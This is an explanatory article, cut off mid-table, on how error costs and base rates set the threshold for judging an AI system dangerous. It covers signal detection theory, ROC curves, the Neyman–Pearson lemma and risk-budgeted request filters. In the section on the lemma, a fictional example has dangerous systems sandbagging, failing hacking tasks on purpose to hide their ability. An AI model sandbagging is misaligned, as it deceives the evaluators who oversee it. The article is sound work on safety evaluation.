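# False alarms and missed dangers: how costs set the bar for judging an AI system dangerous

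## What are the two errors in judging an AI system dangerous?

Nobody can directly observe whether an AI system would, for example, give real help to a person making a biological weapon or break into computer networks without being asked. A developer or regulator deciding whether the system is too dangerous to release therefore has to rely on tests, which AI developers usually call evaluations. Because tests sometimes give the wrong answer, the developer or regulator can make two kinds of error. They can judge a safe system dangerous and hold it back, which is a false alarm, or judge a dangerous system safe and release it, which is a miss.

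With two possible facts about the system and two possible actions, there are four outcomes:

| | Hold | Release |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous system** | Hit (a correct hold) | Miss |
| **Safe system** | False alarm | Correct release |

The table's rows and columns are both simplifications. Danger comes in degrees, so someone has to decide what harm counts, how severe it must be and which safeguards are switched on before classing a system as dangerous or not. A hold may be a delay, a restriction to a small group of users or a cancelled launch. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies the same table to AI regulators and points out that the cost of intervening by mistake depends on the intervention. The type of hold therefore has to be specified before anyone can weigh it.

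The outcome of a decision can be a poor guide to whether the decision was correct. Releasing a dangerous system is a miss even if nobody misuses it. False alarms are even harder to spot afterwards, because nobody sees whether a withheld system would have caused harm.

Other fields use different names for these outcomes. According to Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, a false alarm is a type I error in statistical hypothesis testing and a miss is a type II error, while in medicine a test's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Kaivanto calls the two errors mistaken red-lighting and mistaken green-lighting. The statistical labels apply this way only when the hypothesis under test is "this system is safe." If a developer must instead disprove the hypothesis that its system is dangerous, type I and type II swap places,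 but the meanings of "false alarm" and "miss" stay the same.

The statistical half of this vocabulary dates from the 1930s, when *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) showed how to cap the probability of one error while making that of the other as small as possible. The detection half comes from the radar and communications engineering of the 1950s. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) examined how an observer of a fluctuating voltage should decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wilson Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied the mathematics to human perception. Green and Swets's 1966 textbook became the classic account of what is now called signal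 detection theory. The theory's best-known graph is the ROC curve. *The history of the ROC curve* (Huijzer.xyz, 2024), a blog post that traces the references back, dates the name to 1953 and reports no evidence for the popular story that radar crews used the curve during the Second World War.

### One thousand systems and one test

The numbers in the following example are fictional, because no one has 1,000 comparable AI systems and knows which of them are dangerous.

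Suppose, though, that there are 1,000 such systems and that 50 of them are dangerous. That share, 5%, is the base rate, also called the prior: the probability that a system of this kind is dangerous before anyone has seen a test result. The test flags 90% of the dangerous systems (its detection rate) and 20% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). If the developer holds every system that the test flags and releases every system that it clears, the counts come out like this:

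| | Flagged, so held | Cleared, so released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Safe** | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| **Total** | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

That makes 5 misses and 190 false alarms.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are calculated along the rows. They give the chance that the test flags a system, given whether it is dangerous. A decision-maker knows the test result but not whether the system is dangerous, so they need the percentages calculated down the columns. Of the 235 flagged systems, 45 (19.1%) are dangerous, compared with 5 of the 765 cleared systems (0.65%).

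It is easy to confuse the chance that a dangerous system will be flagged with the chance that a flagged system is dangerous. Someone who hears that a test flags 90% of dangerous systems, and that it has just flagged this one, may well conclude that the system is 90% likely to be dangerous, when the right figure is 19.1%. This mistake, called base-rate neglect, ignores how rare dangerous systems are. Safe systems outnumber them 19 to 1, so a false-alarm rate of 20% produces far more flags than there are dangerous systems. With the same test, a flag would mean an 81.8% chance of danger if 500 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous, and a 2.2% chance if only 5 were.

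There is a quicker route to these figures, which also separates what the test contributes from what people believed beforehand. The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable that result is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. For a flag it is 90% divided by 20%, or 4.5. For a clean result (one with no sign of danger) it is 10% divided by 80%, or one eighth. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

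odds of danger after the result = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of danger before the test are 1 to 19. After a flag they are 4.5 to 19, which is again a probability of 19.1%, and after a clean result they are 1 to 152, or 0.65%. A flag therefore nearly quadruples the probability of danger, but about four in five flagged systems are safe. Whether a 19% chance of danger justifies a hold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which the test does not measure.

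Overall accuracy can be misleading. Holding the systems the test flags and releasing the rest gets 805 of the 1,000 decisions right. Releasing every system without a test gets 950 right, even though it releases all 50 dangerous systems.

Rarity also makes it hard to know how strict to be. Landy gives the examples of airport baggage screeners and radiologists reading mammograms. Bombs and tumours are rare, which is a reason to require strong evidence before raising the alarm, but missing one can be a disaster, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence. Citing a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, he adds that people are bad at choosing how much evidence to require when the chance that the target is present is far from 50%. The study did not examine committees reviewing AI systems, but it would be surprising if they did not have the same difficulty.

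### Moving the cut-off

Many tests give a system a score, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it completes, and flag the system as dangerous if the score is above a cut-off. Dangerous systems score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of safe systems, because a dangerous system can have a bad run and a safe one can do well on tasks that have little to do with real attacks. A cut-off low enough to flag nearly all the dangerous systems will therefore flag many safe ones too. If the cut-off is raised, the test flags fewer safe systems but misses more dangerous ones.

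Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how far apart the two groups are. It is the distance between the average scores of dangerous and safe systems, in standard deviations (a standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average). If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the two error rates are enough to work it out, with a formula that Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out:

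d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the example, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84), or 2.12. Keeping d′ at that value and sliding the cut-off up or down gives the following counts, with the original test in the middle row:

| Cut-off | Misses (of 50 dangerous) | False alarms (of 950 safe) | Chance that a flagged system is dangerous |
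|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | about 449 | about 10% |
| Middle | 5 | 190 | 19.1% |
| High | 16 | about 46 | about 42% |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle prevents 11 misses and adds 144 false alarms, about 13 for each miss prevented. Lowering it again, from middle to low, prevents only 4 more misses and adds 259 false alarms, about 65 for each. Catching the last few dangerous systems adds more false alarms per system because their scores fall among those of many safe systems.

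Plotting the result for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The false-alarm rate runs along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so high that the test flags nothing. It climbs steeply, then flattens towards the top right corner, where the test flags everything. A test no better than a coin toss gives a straight diagonal between those corners. The better the test, the closer its curve comes to the top left corner, where it would flag every dangerous system and no safe one. Kaivanto shows that the slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at that cut-off. As the curve flattens, each further miss avoided brings more false alarms.

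The curve does not show which point on it is right. Peterson and colleagues left that choice to the observer, who has to consider the permissible false-alarm rate, the prior probabilities and the relative importance of the errors.

A difference in cut-off can also be mistaken for a difference in how good the test is. Wixted describes two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other scores 98% and 50%. Averaged over old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, so the first seems to have the better memory. But d′ is about 2 for both, which means they tell old faces from new about equally well, and the second person is readier to say yes. Two safety teams with equally good tests could seem unequal in the same way if one were more cautious.

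Wixted also warns against trying out a test on only one kind of case, a mistake he finds surprisingly common. A person who says yes to all 25 faces from an earlier list may have an excellent memory or may say yes to every face. Similarly, we learn very little from an evaluation that flags every model known to be dangerous until someone also runs it on safe models.

Reducing both errors at once takes a better test, one that moves the whole curve. Kaivanto writes d′ as the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which suggests two ways to raise it. A developer could find tasks on which dangerous and safe systems differ more, or reduce the noise in the measurement, for instance by running each task more often. With d′ at 3, the developer could set the cut-off so that the test flags 48 of the 50 dangerous systems and only about 100 of the 950 safe ones. The test would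 then miss 2 dangerous systems instead of the original 5 and raise about 90 fewer false alarms.

The equal bell curves are a simplifying assumption, and Wixted notes that measured ROC curves often depart from the shape they imply. Wixted adds that, for practical purposes, the area under the curve is often more robust than d′. An area of 1 means the test is perfect, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The test in the example has an area of 0.93.

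### Which decisions have this shape

Kaivanto writes about regulators who either let an innovation spread through society or stop it. The same four outcomes occur at other stages of an AI system's life, with different stakes.

The earliest decision is whether to start or continue a training run, the long computation that produces a model. A hold here means that the system is not built, or not yet. Tests are weakest before the run starts, because there is no system to test and the evidence has to come from its predecessors. The next decision is whether to allow internal use, where a company's own staff use a new model for work such as writing software. A miss at this stage can do damage even if the model is never released to the public. Public release is the case most people have in mind, and the one in the running example.

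The last decision, whether to block a single request from a user, is much smaller and recurs constantly. The two rows of the table are then harmful and harmless requests, and the base rate can be tiny. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful and that a filter has the same error rates as the test above. It blocks 90 of the harmful requests, along with 199,980 harmless ones. A developer might tolerate that false-alarm rate when reviewing a few systems a year, but it would make the product useless, so a filter has to operate at the far left edge of its ROC curve, where false alarms are very rare. The area under the curve is not much help in choosing a filter, because two filters with the same area can differ greatly at that edge.

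## What does it mean to cap one error and minimise the other?

The oldest systematic way to choose a point on the ROC curve, from Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper, is to cap one error, say at one time in a hundred, and then make the other as rare as possible.

Neyman and Pearson arrived at this method because they doubted that probability theory alone could ever show whether a hypothesis about one particular case was true. They instead proposed what they called a "rule of behaviour", in which a person calculates a number from the observations, rejects the hypothesis if the number is above a cut-off, and otherwise accepts it. Someone who follows this rule knows how often they will be wrong in the long run, but not whether they are wrong in a particular case.

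That is awkward for a developer with a single model to judge. Mayo (1992) argues, however, that Pearson never accepted the purely behavioural reading and wanted tests that help people learn what caused a result. On Mayo's reading, error rates matter in the single case too. If a test almost never clears dangerous systems, then a pass is evidence that the particular system tested is not dangerous.

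### The lemma and why it is true

Suppose the hypothesis under test is "this system is safe" and a developer wants a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. A test that flags almost nothing will meet that cap, but so will many other tests, and some of them catch far more of the dangerous systems than others.

The following figures for a set of hacking tasks are fictional. Some of the dangerous systems fail every task to hide their ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

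| Result | Chance if safe | Chance if dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes all tasks | 2% | 35% | 17.5 |
| Completes most | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| Completes about half | 20% | 14% | 0.7 |
| Completes a few | 62% | 11% | 0.18 |
| Completes none | 8% | 24% | 3 |

The developer will accept false alarms on at most 10% of safe systems. Flagging the systems that complete all the tasks produces false alarms on 2% of safe systems and catches 35% of dangerous ones. With the remaining 8 percentage points, the developer could also flag either the systems that complete most of the tasks, which raises the detection rate to 51%, or those that complete none, which raises it to 59%. Both options add the same number of false alarms, so it is better to flag the systems that complete none, the result with the higher likelihood ratio.

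By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that flags every result whose likelihood ratio is above some cut-off has at least as high a detection rate as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. The cap on the false-alarm rate determines the cut-off. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, many people call the lemma the fundamental lemma of mathematical statistics.

The general proof uses the same swap. It compares the likelihood-ratio test, with its cut-off at some value *t*, to any rival test with the same false-alarm rate. Results that both tests flag add equally to both detection rates, so the comparison depends only on results that one test flags and the other does not. Because the false-alarm rates are equal, a safe system has the same probability, *q*, of producing a result that only the likelihood-ratio test flags as of producing one that only the rival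 flags. Each result that only the likelihood-ratio test flags is at least *t* times as probable if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, so together these results add at least *t* × *q* to that test's detection rate. The results that only the rival flags have ratios below the cut-off, so they add at most *t* × *q* to the rival's detection rate. The rival's detection rate therefore cannot be higher than the likelihood-ratio test's.

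Under the lemma, the best test uses a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, which is not always the same as a cut-off on the score. In the table, flagging the highest scorers would give the 51% test. The two cut-offs are equivalent when the scores of safe and dangerous systems follow bell curves of equal width, because the likelihood ratio then rises steadily with the score. Neyman and Pearson show that in this case the same cut-off is best no matter how far the dangerous systems' average score is above the safe systems' average. If the dangerous systems' scores are more spread out, the best test flags both unusually high and unusually low scores.

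They also show how much a poor choice of measure can raise the rate of misses. In one example, a statistician takes five measurements from a population with a known average and tests whether its spread is larger than supposed, with a 1% cap on the chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If the true spread is double the supposed one, the best test misses this 42% of the time. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which doesn't use the known average, misses it 49% of the time. Both tests meet the cap, so someone who checked only the cap would think them equally good.

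### Choosing which error to cap

Nothing in the lemma says that the capped error must be the false alarm. Neyman and Pearson recall a problem that Laplace had considered, about how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends, they write, on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous released criminals are and what people currently think about the ethics of punishment. Mathematics can show how to control and minimise the two risks, but "just how the balance should be struck, must be left to the investigator." (Who should count as the investigator when strangers bear the risk is a separate dispute.)

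In practice, convention often determines the balance between the two error rates. *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (2018) reports that researchers planning an experiment usually start by setting a low type I rate and only then turn to other considerations. *Introduction to Justifying Alpha Levels*, a software guide, cites the psychologist Jacob Cohen's view that type I errors are four times as bad as type II errors, which would fit limits of 5% for type I and 20% for type II. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where a type I error means announcing an effect that does not exist. If an AI developer uses the same limits to test the hypothesis "this system is safe", it accepts a miss rate four times its false-alarm rate. Few people would deliberately choose that if a miss could mean giving someone real help with a biological weapon.

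### Testing "dangerous" instead of "safe"

A developer can instead start from the hypothesis that its system is dangerous and release the system only if the test rejects that. The cap on type I errors then falls on misses. For the 1,000 systems in the running example, where d′ is 2.12, a 1% cap gives very different results depending on the hypothesis:

| Hypothesis under test | Capped at 1% | Misses (of 50 dangerous) | False alarms (of 950 safe) |
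|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | False alarms | about 29 | about 10 |
| "Dangerous" | Misses | fewer than 1 | about 551 |

These are two cut-offs for the same test, at opposite ends of one ROC curve. The developer could get the bottom row while still testing the hypothesis "safe" by capping false alarms at 58%, but hardly anyone would think of setting a cap that high. People set a low cap on whichever error they cap, so the wording of the hypothesis strongly affects where the cut-off falls.

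The choice of hypothesis matters most when the test is poor. On a worthless test, safe and dangerous systems score alike. If the hypothesis is "safe" and false alarms are capped at 1%, 99% of dangerous systems pass, and the developer can truthfully report that it found no significant evidence of danger. If the hypothesis is "dangerous" and misses are capped at 1%, the same test holds back 99% of safe systems, because an inconclusive result no longer counts as a pass. A developer in a hurry has little reason to improve a weak test under the first arrangement, but under the second, a better test lets it release more of its safe systems.

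The two starting points correspond to positions in the debate over AI regulation. Kaivanto quotes supporters of "permissionless innovation", who would allow a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, and the strictest version he discusses demands scientific evidence that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto reads this as a 100% standard of proof, stricter than "beyond a reasonable doubt". That amounts to capping misses at zero. If scores follow a bell curve, a dangerous system could score below any cut-off, so the only way to comply is to hold every system.

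### What a 1% cap on misses costs

With scores on bell curves of equal width, the cost of a miss cap depends only on d′. For the test to miss just 1% of dangerous systems, the cut-off has to sit 2.33 standard deviations below their average score. The average safe system scores d′ standard deviations below the average dangerous one. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe systems that still score above the cut-off:

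false-alarm rate = Φ(2.33 − d′)

Here Φ is the reverse of the z in the formula for d′: it turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion.

| d′ | False-alarm rate with misses capped at 1% | False alarms among 950 safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | about 862 |
| 2 | 63% | about 597 |
| 3 | 25% | about 238 |
| 4 | 5% | about 45 |

If misses are capped at 1%, a test with a d′ of 2, which would be respectable in many fields, would hold back nearly two-thirds of the safe systems. Even at a d′ of 3, tightening the cap from 1% to 0.1% raises the false-alarm rate from 25% to 54%.

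More testing can help a great deal, but only with some kinds of noise. If a system's score varies only by chance from run to run, averaging four independent runs halves the noise and doubles d′. A test with a d′ of 2 would then have a d′ of 4, and its false-alarm rate would fall from 63% to 5%. But if the scores overlap because some dangerous systems are bad at the test's tasks, repeating those tasks will not separate them from the safe ones.

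A more basic difficulty, which the table doesn't show, is that the developer can't place the cut-off without knowing how the lowest-scoring 1% of dangerous systems would score. Estimating that directly would take hundreds of systems known to be dangerous, and nobody has them. The developer instead assumes that the scores follow a bell curve even at the low end, where a sandbagging system would appear.

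### Filters with a risk budget

Filters that judge individual requests suit the method better, because developers can collect thousands of labelled examples and measure how often the harmful ones occur. In October 2026, Messoudi and Mansar tested several ways of setting the cut-off for such filters in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*. They mainly studied fast models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of writing text. Four of their six datasets concerned danger: two of user prompts, one of prompt injections (attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input) and one of recorded runs by AI agents. The other two concerned the relevance of search results, and the totals below include them.

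They cap the false omission rate, which is the share of harmful items among those the filter lets through, rather than the miss rate. The two rates can differ widely. In the running example, the test misses 10% of dangerous systems, but only 0.65% of the systems it clears are dangerous.

Messoudi and Mansar compared three rules for meeting a given risk budget. The naive rule treats the model's score as a probability, so with a 5% budget it lets through anything scoring below 0.05. The empirical rule picks the cut-off that blocks the fewest harmless items while staying within the budget on a sample of labelled examples. Learn Then Test (LTT) applies the swapped hypothesis. It assumes that a cut-off breaks the budget and approves it only if the labelled examples give enough evidence to reject that assumption, with at most a 10% chance of approving any cut-off that is over budget. If no cut-off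 passes, the filter blocks everything. With a 5% budget, LTT can't approve a cut-off until the sample contains at least 45 let-through examples, even if the filter makes no mistakes on them, because a filter exactly at the limit would have about a 10% chance of getting 45 right by luck.

They ran 47 combinations of model and dataset at six budgets from 5% to 50%, which makes 282 settings:

| Rule | Settings where the filter let anything through | Of these, over budget on new data |
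|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42.0%) |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7%) |
| LTT | 153 | 12 (7.8%) |

The empirical rule did poorly because it tends to choose a cut-off right at the edge of the budget, so sampling luck puts it over about half the time, though usually not by much (1.2 percentage points on average). The naive rule's failures were much larger. At a 15% budget on one prompt dataset, 60.9% of what one model let through was harmful. The naive rule could also be needlessly strict. On another prompt dataset, it let through only 68.7% of harmless prompts with one model, while LTT safely let through 96.8% with the same model.

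The tradeoff for LTT's reliability was that it often found no acceptable cut-off. This happened in 129 of the 282 settings, and in 37 of the 47 settings at the 5% budget.

The guarantee holds only if future inputs resemble the labelled sample, and attackers have a strong incentive to send inputs that don't. The test data also differed greatly from ordinary traffic, since between 44% and 67% of the items were harmful (or, in the search datasets, relevant). A budget on the false omission rate is easy to meet when harmful requests are rare. If only 100 requests in a million are harmful, a filter that lets everything through has a false omission rate of 0.01%, well within a 5% budget. A cap on the miss rate would rule out that filter, because it misses every harmful request.

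### One cap for every case?

The main advantage of capping the miss rate is that it requires no base rate. If the cap is 1%, a dangerous system has at most a 1% chance of being cleared, whether dangerous systems are one in two or one in a thousand. People who disagree about how likely danger is can still agree on the rule. Neyman and Pearson add that when one test is best against every alternative, knowing how probable each alternative is would not improve it. They accept that these probabilities may matter when the best test depends on the alternative, which seems to be the case for an AI system that could be dangerous in several unrelated ways.

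But a rule that can be set without knowing the base rate also does not adjust to it. Suppose the developer in the running example moves from the original cut-off, which misses 10% of dangerous systems, to the one that misses 1%. If 500 of the 1,000 systems are dangerous, this adds about 4 false alarms for every miss it prevents. With 50 dangerous systems it adds about 80, and with 5 it adds about 840. It is hard to think of anyone who would be happy with all three trade-offs. A fixed cap also applies equally to a model that might help with petty fraud and one that might help with a biological weapon.

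Scientists have had a similar argument about alpha, the cap on type I errors. In 2017 Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering the usual alpha for new discoveries from 5% to 0.5%. In *Justify Your Alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues replied that this would replace one arbitrary number with another. They calculated that in a common type of experiment the stricter level would require 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting a real effect, leaving less money for repeating other people's studies. They wanted researchers to choose an alpha for each study and justify it before collecting data, ideally by comparing costs and benefits. Neyman would probably have approved, since he wrote in 1957 that the level should depend on the circumstances of each problem (quoted in Lakens, 2019).

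One way to choose alpha, which *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (2024) traces to Mudge and colleagues, is to minimise a cost-weighted sum of the two error rates. Lakens and Maier (2025), in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, provide software that minimises or balances the errors. But a full justification needs the costs and priors that the cap allowed everyone to avoid specifying. The primer that goes with the software, also called *Justify Your Alpha*, lists the difficulty of specifying them among the method's limitations. Lakens and colleagues object that the prior odds of a hypothesis mean little until someone says which set of hypotheses it belongs to, and "AI systems of this kind" is at least as vague.

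The demand to justify the cap in advance does not depend on those numbers. If a developer commits to a cut-off and publishes its reasons before anyone has seen the new model's scores, it cannot later choose whichever cut-off the model passes.

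## How probable must danger be to justify stopping a release?

A fixed cap leaves out the base rate and how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. A developer willing to put numbers on both can calculate how probable danger must be before holding the release is the better choice.

Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost L units, so that L is the cost ratio, and let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, given everything the developer knows. Holding the system is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of a hold (the average over many decisions like this one) is 1 − p. Releasing it is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of a release is p × L. A hold is cheaper when p × L is greater than 1 − p, which comes to the same thing as:

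hold if p > p*, where p* = 1/(1 + L)

The stopping probability, p*, is 50% if the two errors are equally bad. It is 25% if a miss is 3 times as bad as a false alarm, 0.99% if it is 100 times as bad and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as bad. If a miss is L times as bad as a false alarm, the rule is to hold the release when the odds of danger are higher than 1 to L. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this odds rule to AI releases, as a step towards calculating how many clean trials a developer needs.

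When a low probability of danger is enough to justify a hold, most holds will be false alarms. With L at 100, a developer should hold a system that is 98% likely to be safe, and about 98 of every 100 such holds will be false alarms. This rate alone doesn't show that the bar is wrong. A critic would have to argue that L is lower, or danger less probable, than the developer thinks.

L can also be below 1. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the formula to an AI-aided system that decides whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order or out of sequence. Its main results assume that wrongly taking a kidney out of sequence is half as costly as wrongly keeping it in, so the system keeps a kidney in sequence only if the probability that this is right is at least two-thirds.

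According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the same formula to medicine in 1975 as the treatment threshold, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor should treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. B/H corresponds to L. They add that few doctors use the model, because its thresholds often look implausibly far from those they follow in practice.

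### Counting all four outcomes

The simple rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Usually they do cost something, so a fuller version needs a cost for each of the four outcomes. The expected cost of a hold is then p × (cost of a correct hold) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). For a release it is p × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (cost of a correct release). Comparing the two gives the same rule as before, with L now standing for a ratio of differences:

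L = (miss − correct hold) / (false alarm − correct release)

Bayes' rule turns this into a bar for the test result itself. The developer should hold if:

likelihood ratio > odds of safety before the test × (false alarm − correct release) / (miss − correct hold)

The right-hand side is the critical likelihood ratio. Kaivanto derives the same expression as the slope of the ROC curve at the point where expected loss is lowest.

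Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, give an example from lead poisoning tests, using estimates that DeBaun and Sox published in 1991. A missed case costs $6,159, a detected case $4,361, a false alarm $168 and a correct all-clear $63. A miss therefore costs $1,798 more than a detected case, and a false alarm costs $105 more than a correct all-clear. L, the ratio of these differences, is about 17, so the treatment threshold is 5.5%. Comparing only the costs of the two errors would give an L of 37 and a threshold about half as high.

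The same subtraction could make L much smaller for an AI system. If a competitor is about to release a system with the same dangerous ability, holding this one back prevents little of the harm, and a correct hold leaves society nearly as badly off as a miss would.

A hold can also create dangers. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some replacements were toxic in animal tests, and their higher price slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Side effects like these add to the cost of intervening whether or not the original danger was real. They raise the critical likelihood ratio by making the top of the cost fraction larger and the bottom smaller.

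Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same harm twice. Doctors prescribing a drug to prevent another blood clot may define the disease as having another clot. The risk of a clot then enters both the probability of disease and the cost of leaving it untreated. The same mistake is easy to make with the word "dangerous". If it means "able to help someone make a biological weapon", the cost of a miss should allow for the chance that nobody ever uses the system that way. If it means "will lead to an attack", p already includes that chance, and discounting the cost as well would set the stopping probability too high.

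### When a test cannot change the decision

In the running example, 5% of the 1,000 systems are dangerous. A flag raises the probability of danger to 19.1%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.65%. The table gives the total cost of three policies, counting each false alarm as 1:

| L | p* | Release all | Hold all | Follow the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 150 | 950 | 205 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 5,000 | 950 | 690 |
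| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50,000 | 950 | 5,190 |

When L is 3, even a flagged system's probability of being dangerous is below the 25% bar, so the developer does best to release every system. When L is 1,000, even a cleared system's probability is above the bar, so the developer does best to hold every system. Of these three cases, the test is worth following only when L is 100.

The odds that a flagged system is dangerous are 4.5 to 19, so holding it is worthwhile once L is above 19/4.5, or about 4.2. For a cleared system, the odds are 1 to 152, so holding it is worthwhile once L is above 152. The test can therefore change the decision only if L is between about 4.2 and 152. Without a test, the developer would release every system if L were below 19 and hold every system if it were above 19.

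Outside that range the test is just as informative as inside it, but neither a flag nor a clean result moves the probability across the bar, so the developer does the same thing either way. (The results may still be useful for something else, such as deciding which safeguards to build.)

*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, describes the same situation in patients with typical angina, a chest pain linked to exertion. About 90% of them have coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the probability to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so they would treat these patients whatever the test result. The test's likelihood ratio for an abnormal result is about 4.7, almost the same as that of a flag in the running example.

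Pauker and Kassirer turned this into a general procedure in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived a "testing" threshold and a higher "test-treatment" threshold, and a doctor should test only when the probability of disease is between the two. Below that range the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above it the doctor should treat without testing. For the test in the running example, with L at 100 and ignoring the cost of the test itself, the thresholds are 0.22% and 7.4%. The base rate of 5% is between them, but a developer who thought that 10% of such systems were dangerous would have no use for this test. The range is narrower if the test itself is costly or risky.

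These calculations treat the test's cut-off as fixed. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that this assumption leads doctors to test too little, because many tests give a graded score and the best cut-off depends on the probability of disease. The same assumption understates the test's value in the running example. With L at 1,000, the developer could lower the cut-off until the test flags about 750 of the 950 safe systems, then release the other 200 or so with less than one chance in ten of a miss. The total cost would fall from 950 to about 835. With L at 3, a much stricter cut-off would reduce the cost from 150 to about 89. The range from 4.2 to 152 therefore applies only to a test that reports "flagged" or "cleared", and a developer who can see the scores should not call a test useless just because L falls outside that range.

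### Red, amber and green lights

Even with a movable cut-off, though, lopsided costs can make the test nearly irrelevant. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the formula that Kaivanto derives for the best cut-off comes to:

best cut-off = d′/2 + ln(odds of safety / L) / d′

The cut-off is measured in standard deviations above the average safe system's score, and ln is the natural logarithm. The cut-off falls as L grows, until almost every system scores above it, and rises as L shrinks, until almost none does.

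Kaivanto uses these two extremes to reconcile two rival principles in AI policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Under the innovation principle, which a European industry group has promoted since 2013, EU institutions should fully assess how their proposals would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of both principles amount to counting the costs of both errors, so a regulator can follow both. The regulator gives a red light when misses are so much worse than false alarms that it would intervene at almost any score, and a green light when false alarms are so much worse than misses that it would intervene at almost none. He recommends that it "wait and monitor" in the amber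 range between them.

The amber label fits the basic model only loosely, because the model has one decision date and no option to wait. Even in the amber range, a regulator who followed it would hold or release each system according to its score. (Kaivanto would include the value of waiting to learn more in the cost of a miss.) The range is more useful as a guide to when evidence can change the decision.

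In his illustration, a red light means the best false-alarm rate is at least about 99.7%. His formula then gives how unequal the costs must be after the cost of a miss is multiplied by the share of dangerous systems and the cost of a false alarm by the share of safe ones. The last two columns convert this into values of L for a base rate of 5%. For the green light, the columns use the symmetric standard, a detection rate of about 0.3%.

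| d′ | Weighted cost ratio for a red light | Red light if L is above | Green light if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 | about 85 | about 4 |
| 1 | 26 to 1 | about 490 | about 0.7 |
| 2 | 1,800 to 1 | about 34,000 | about 0.01 |

When a test is weak, no score is strong evidence, so moderately lopsided costs are enough to settle the decision. A score two standard deviations below the average safe system divides the odds of danger by about 3 if d′ is 0.5, and by about 400 if d′ is 2. A factor of 400 is enough to outweigh a very high cost ratio.

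The red-light figures depend heavily on the 99.7% threshold for the false-alarm rate. If the threshold were 95%, the weighted ratio at a d′ of 2 would be about 200 to 1 instead of 1,800 to 1. Kaivanto lets the regulator choose this tolerance, so two regulators who agree about the costs and the test could still assign different lights.

When d′ is zero, the amber range disappears. Every score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the test doesn't change the probability of danger. With a 5% base rate, anyone whose L is above 19 will want every system held, and anyone whose L is below 19 will want every system released. Kaivanto suggests that this happens when people stop trusting the science. For someone who thinks that evaluators are incompetent or biased, the tests in effect have a d′ of zero, however good they really are. The public then splits according to how people see the costs, and further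 test results don't reduce the disagreement. If he is right, a test that both sides trusted could narrow a dispute that seems to be entirely about values.

Better tests have a less obvious effect too. The next table keeps L at 100 and the base rate at 5%, and sets the cheapest cut-off for each value of d′:

| d′ | Misses (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 950 | 950 |
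| 1 | 0.8 | 833 | 910 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 411 | 579 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 163 | 263 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 54 | 93 |

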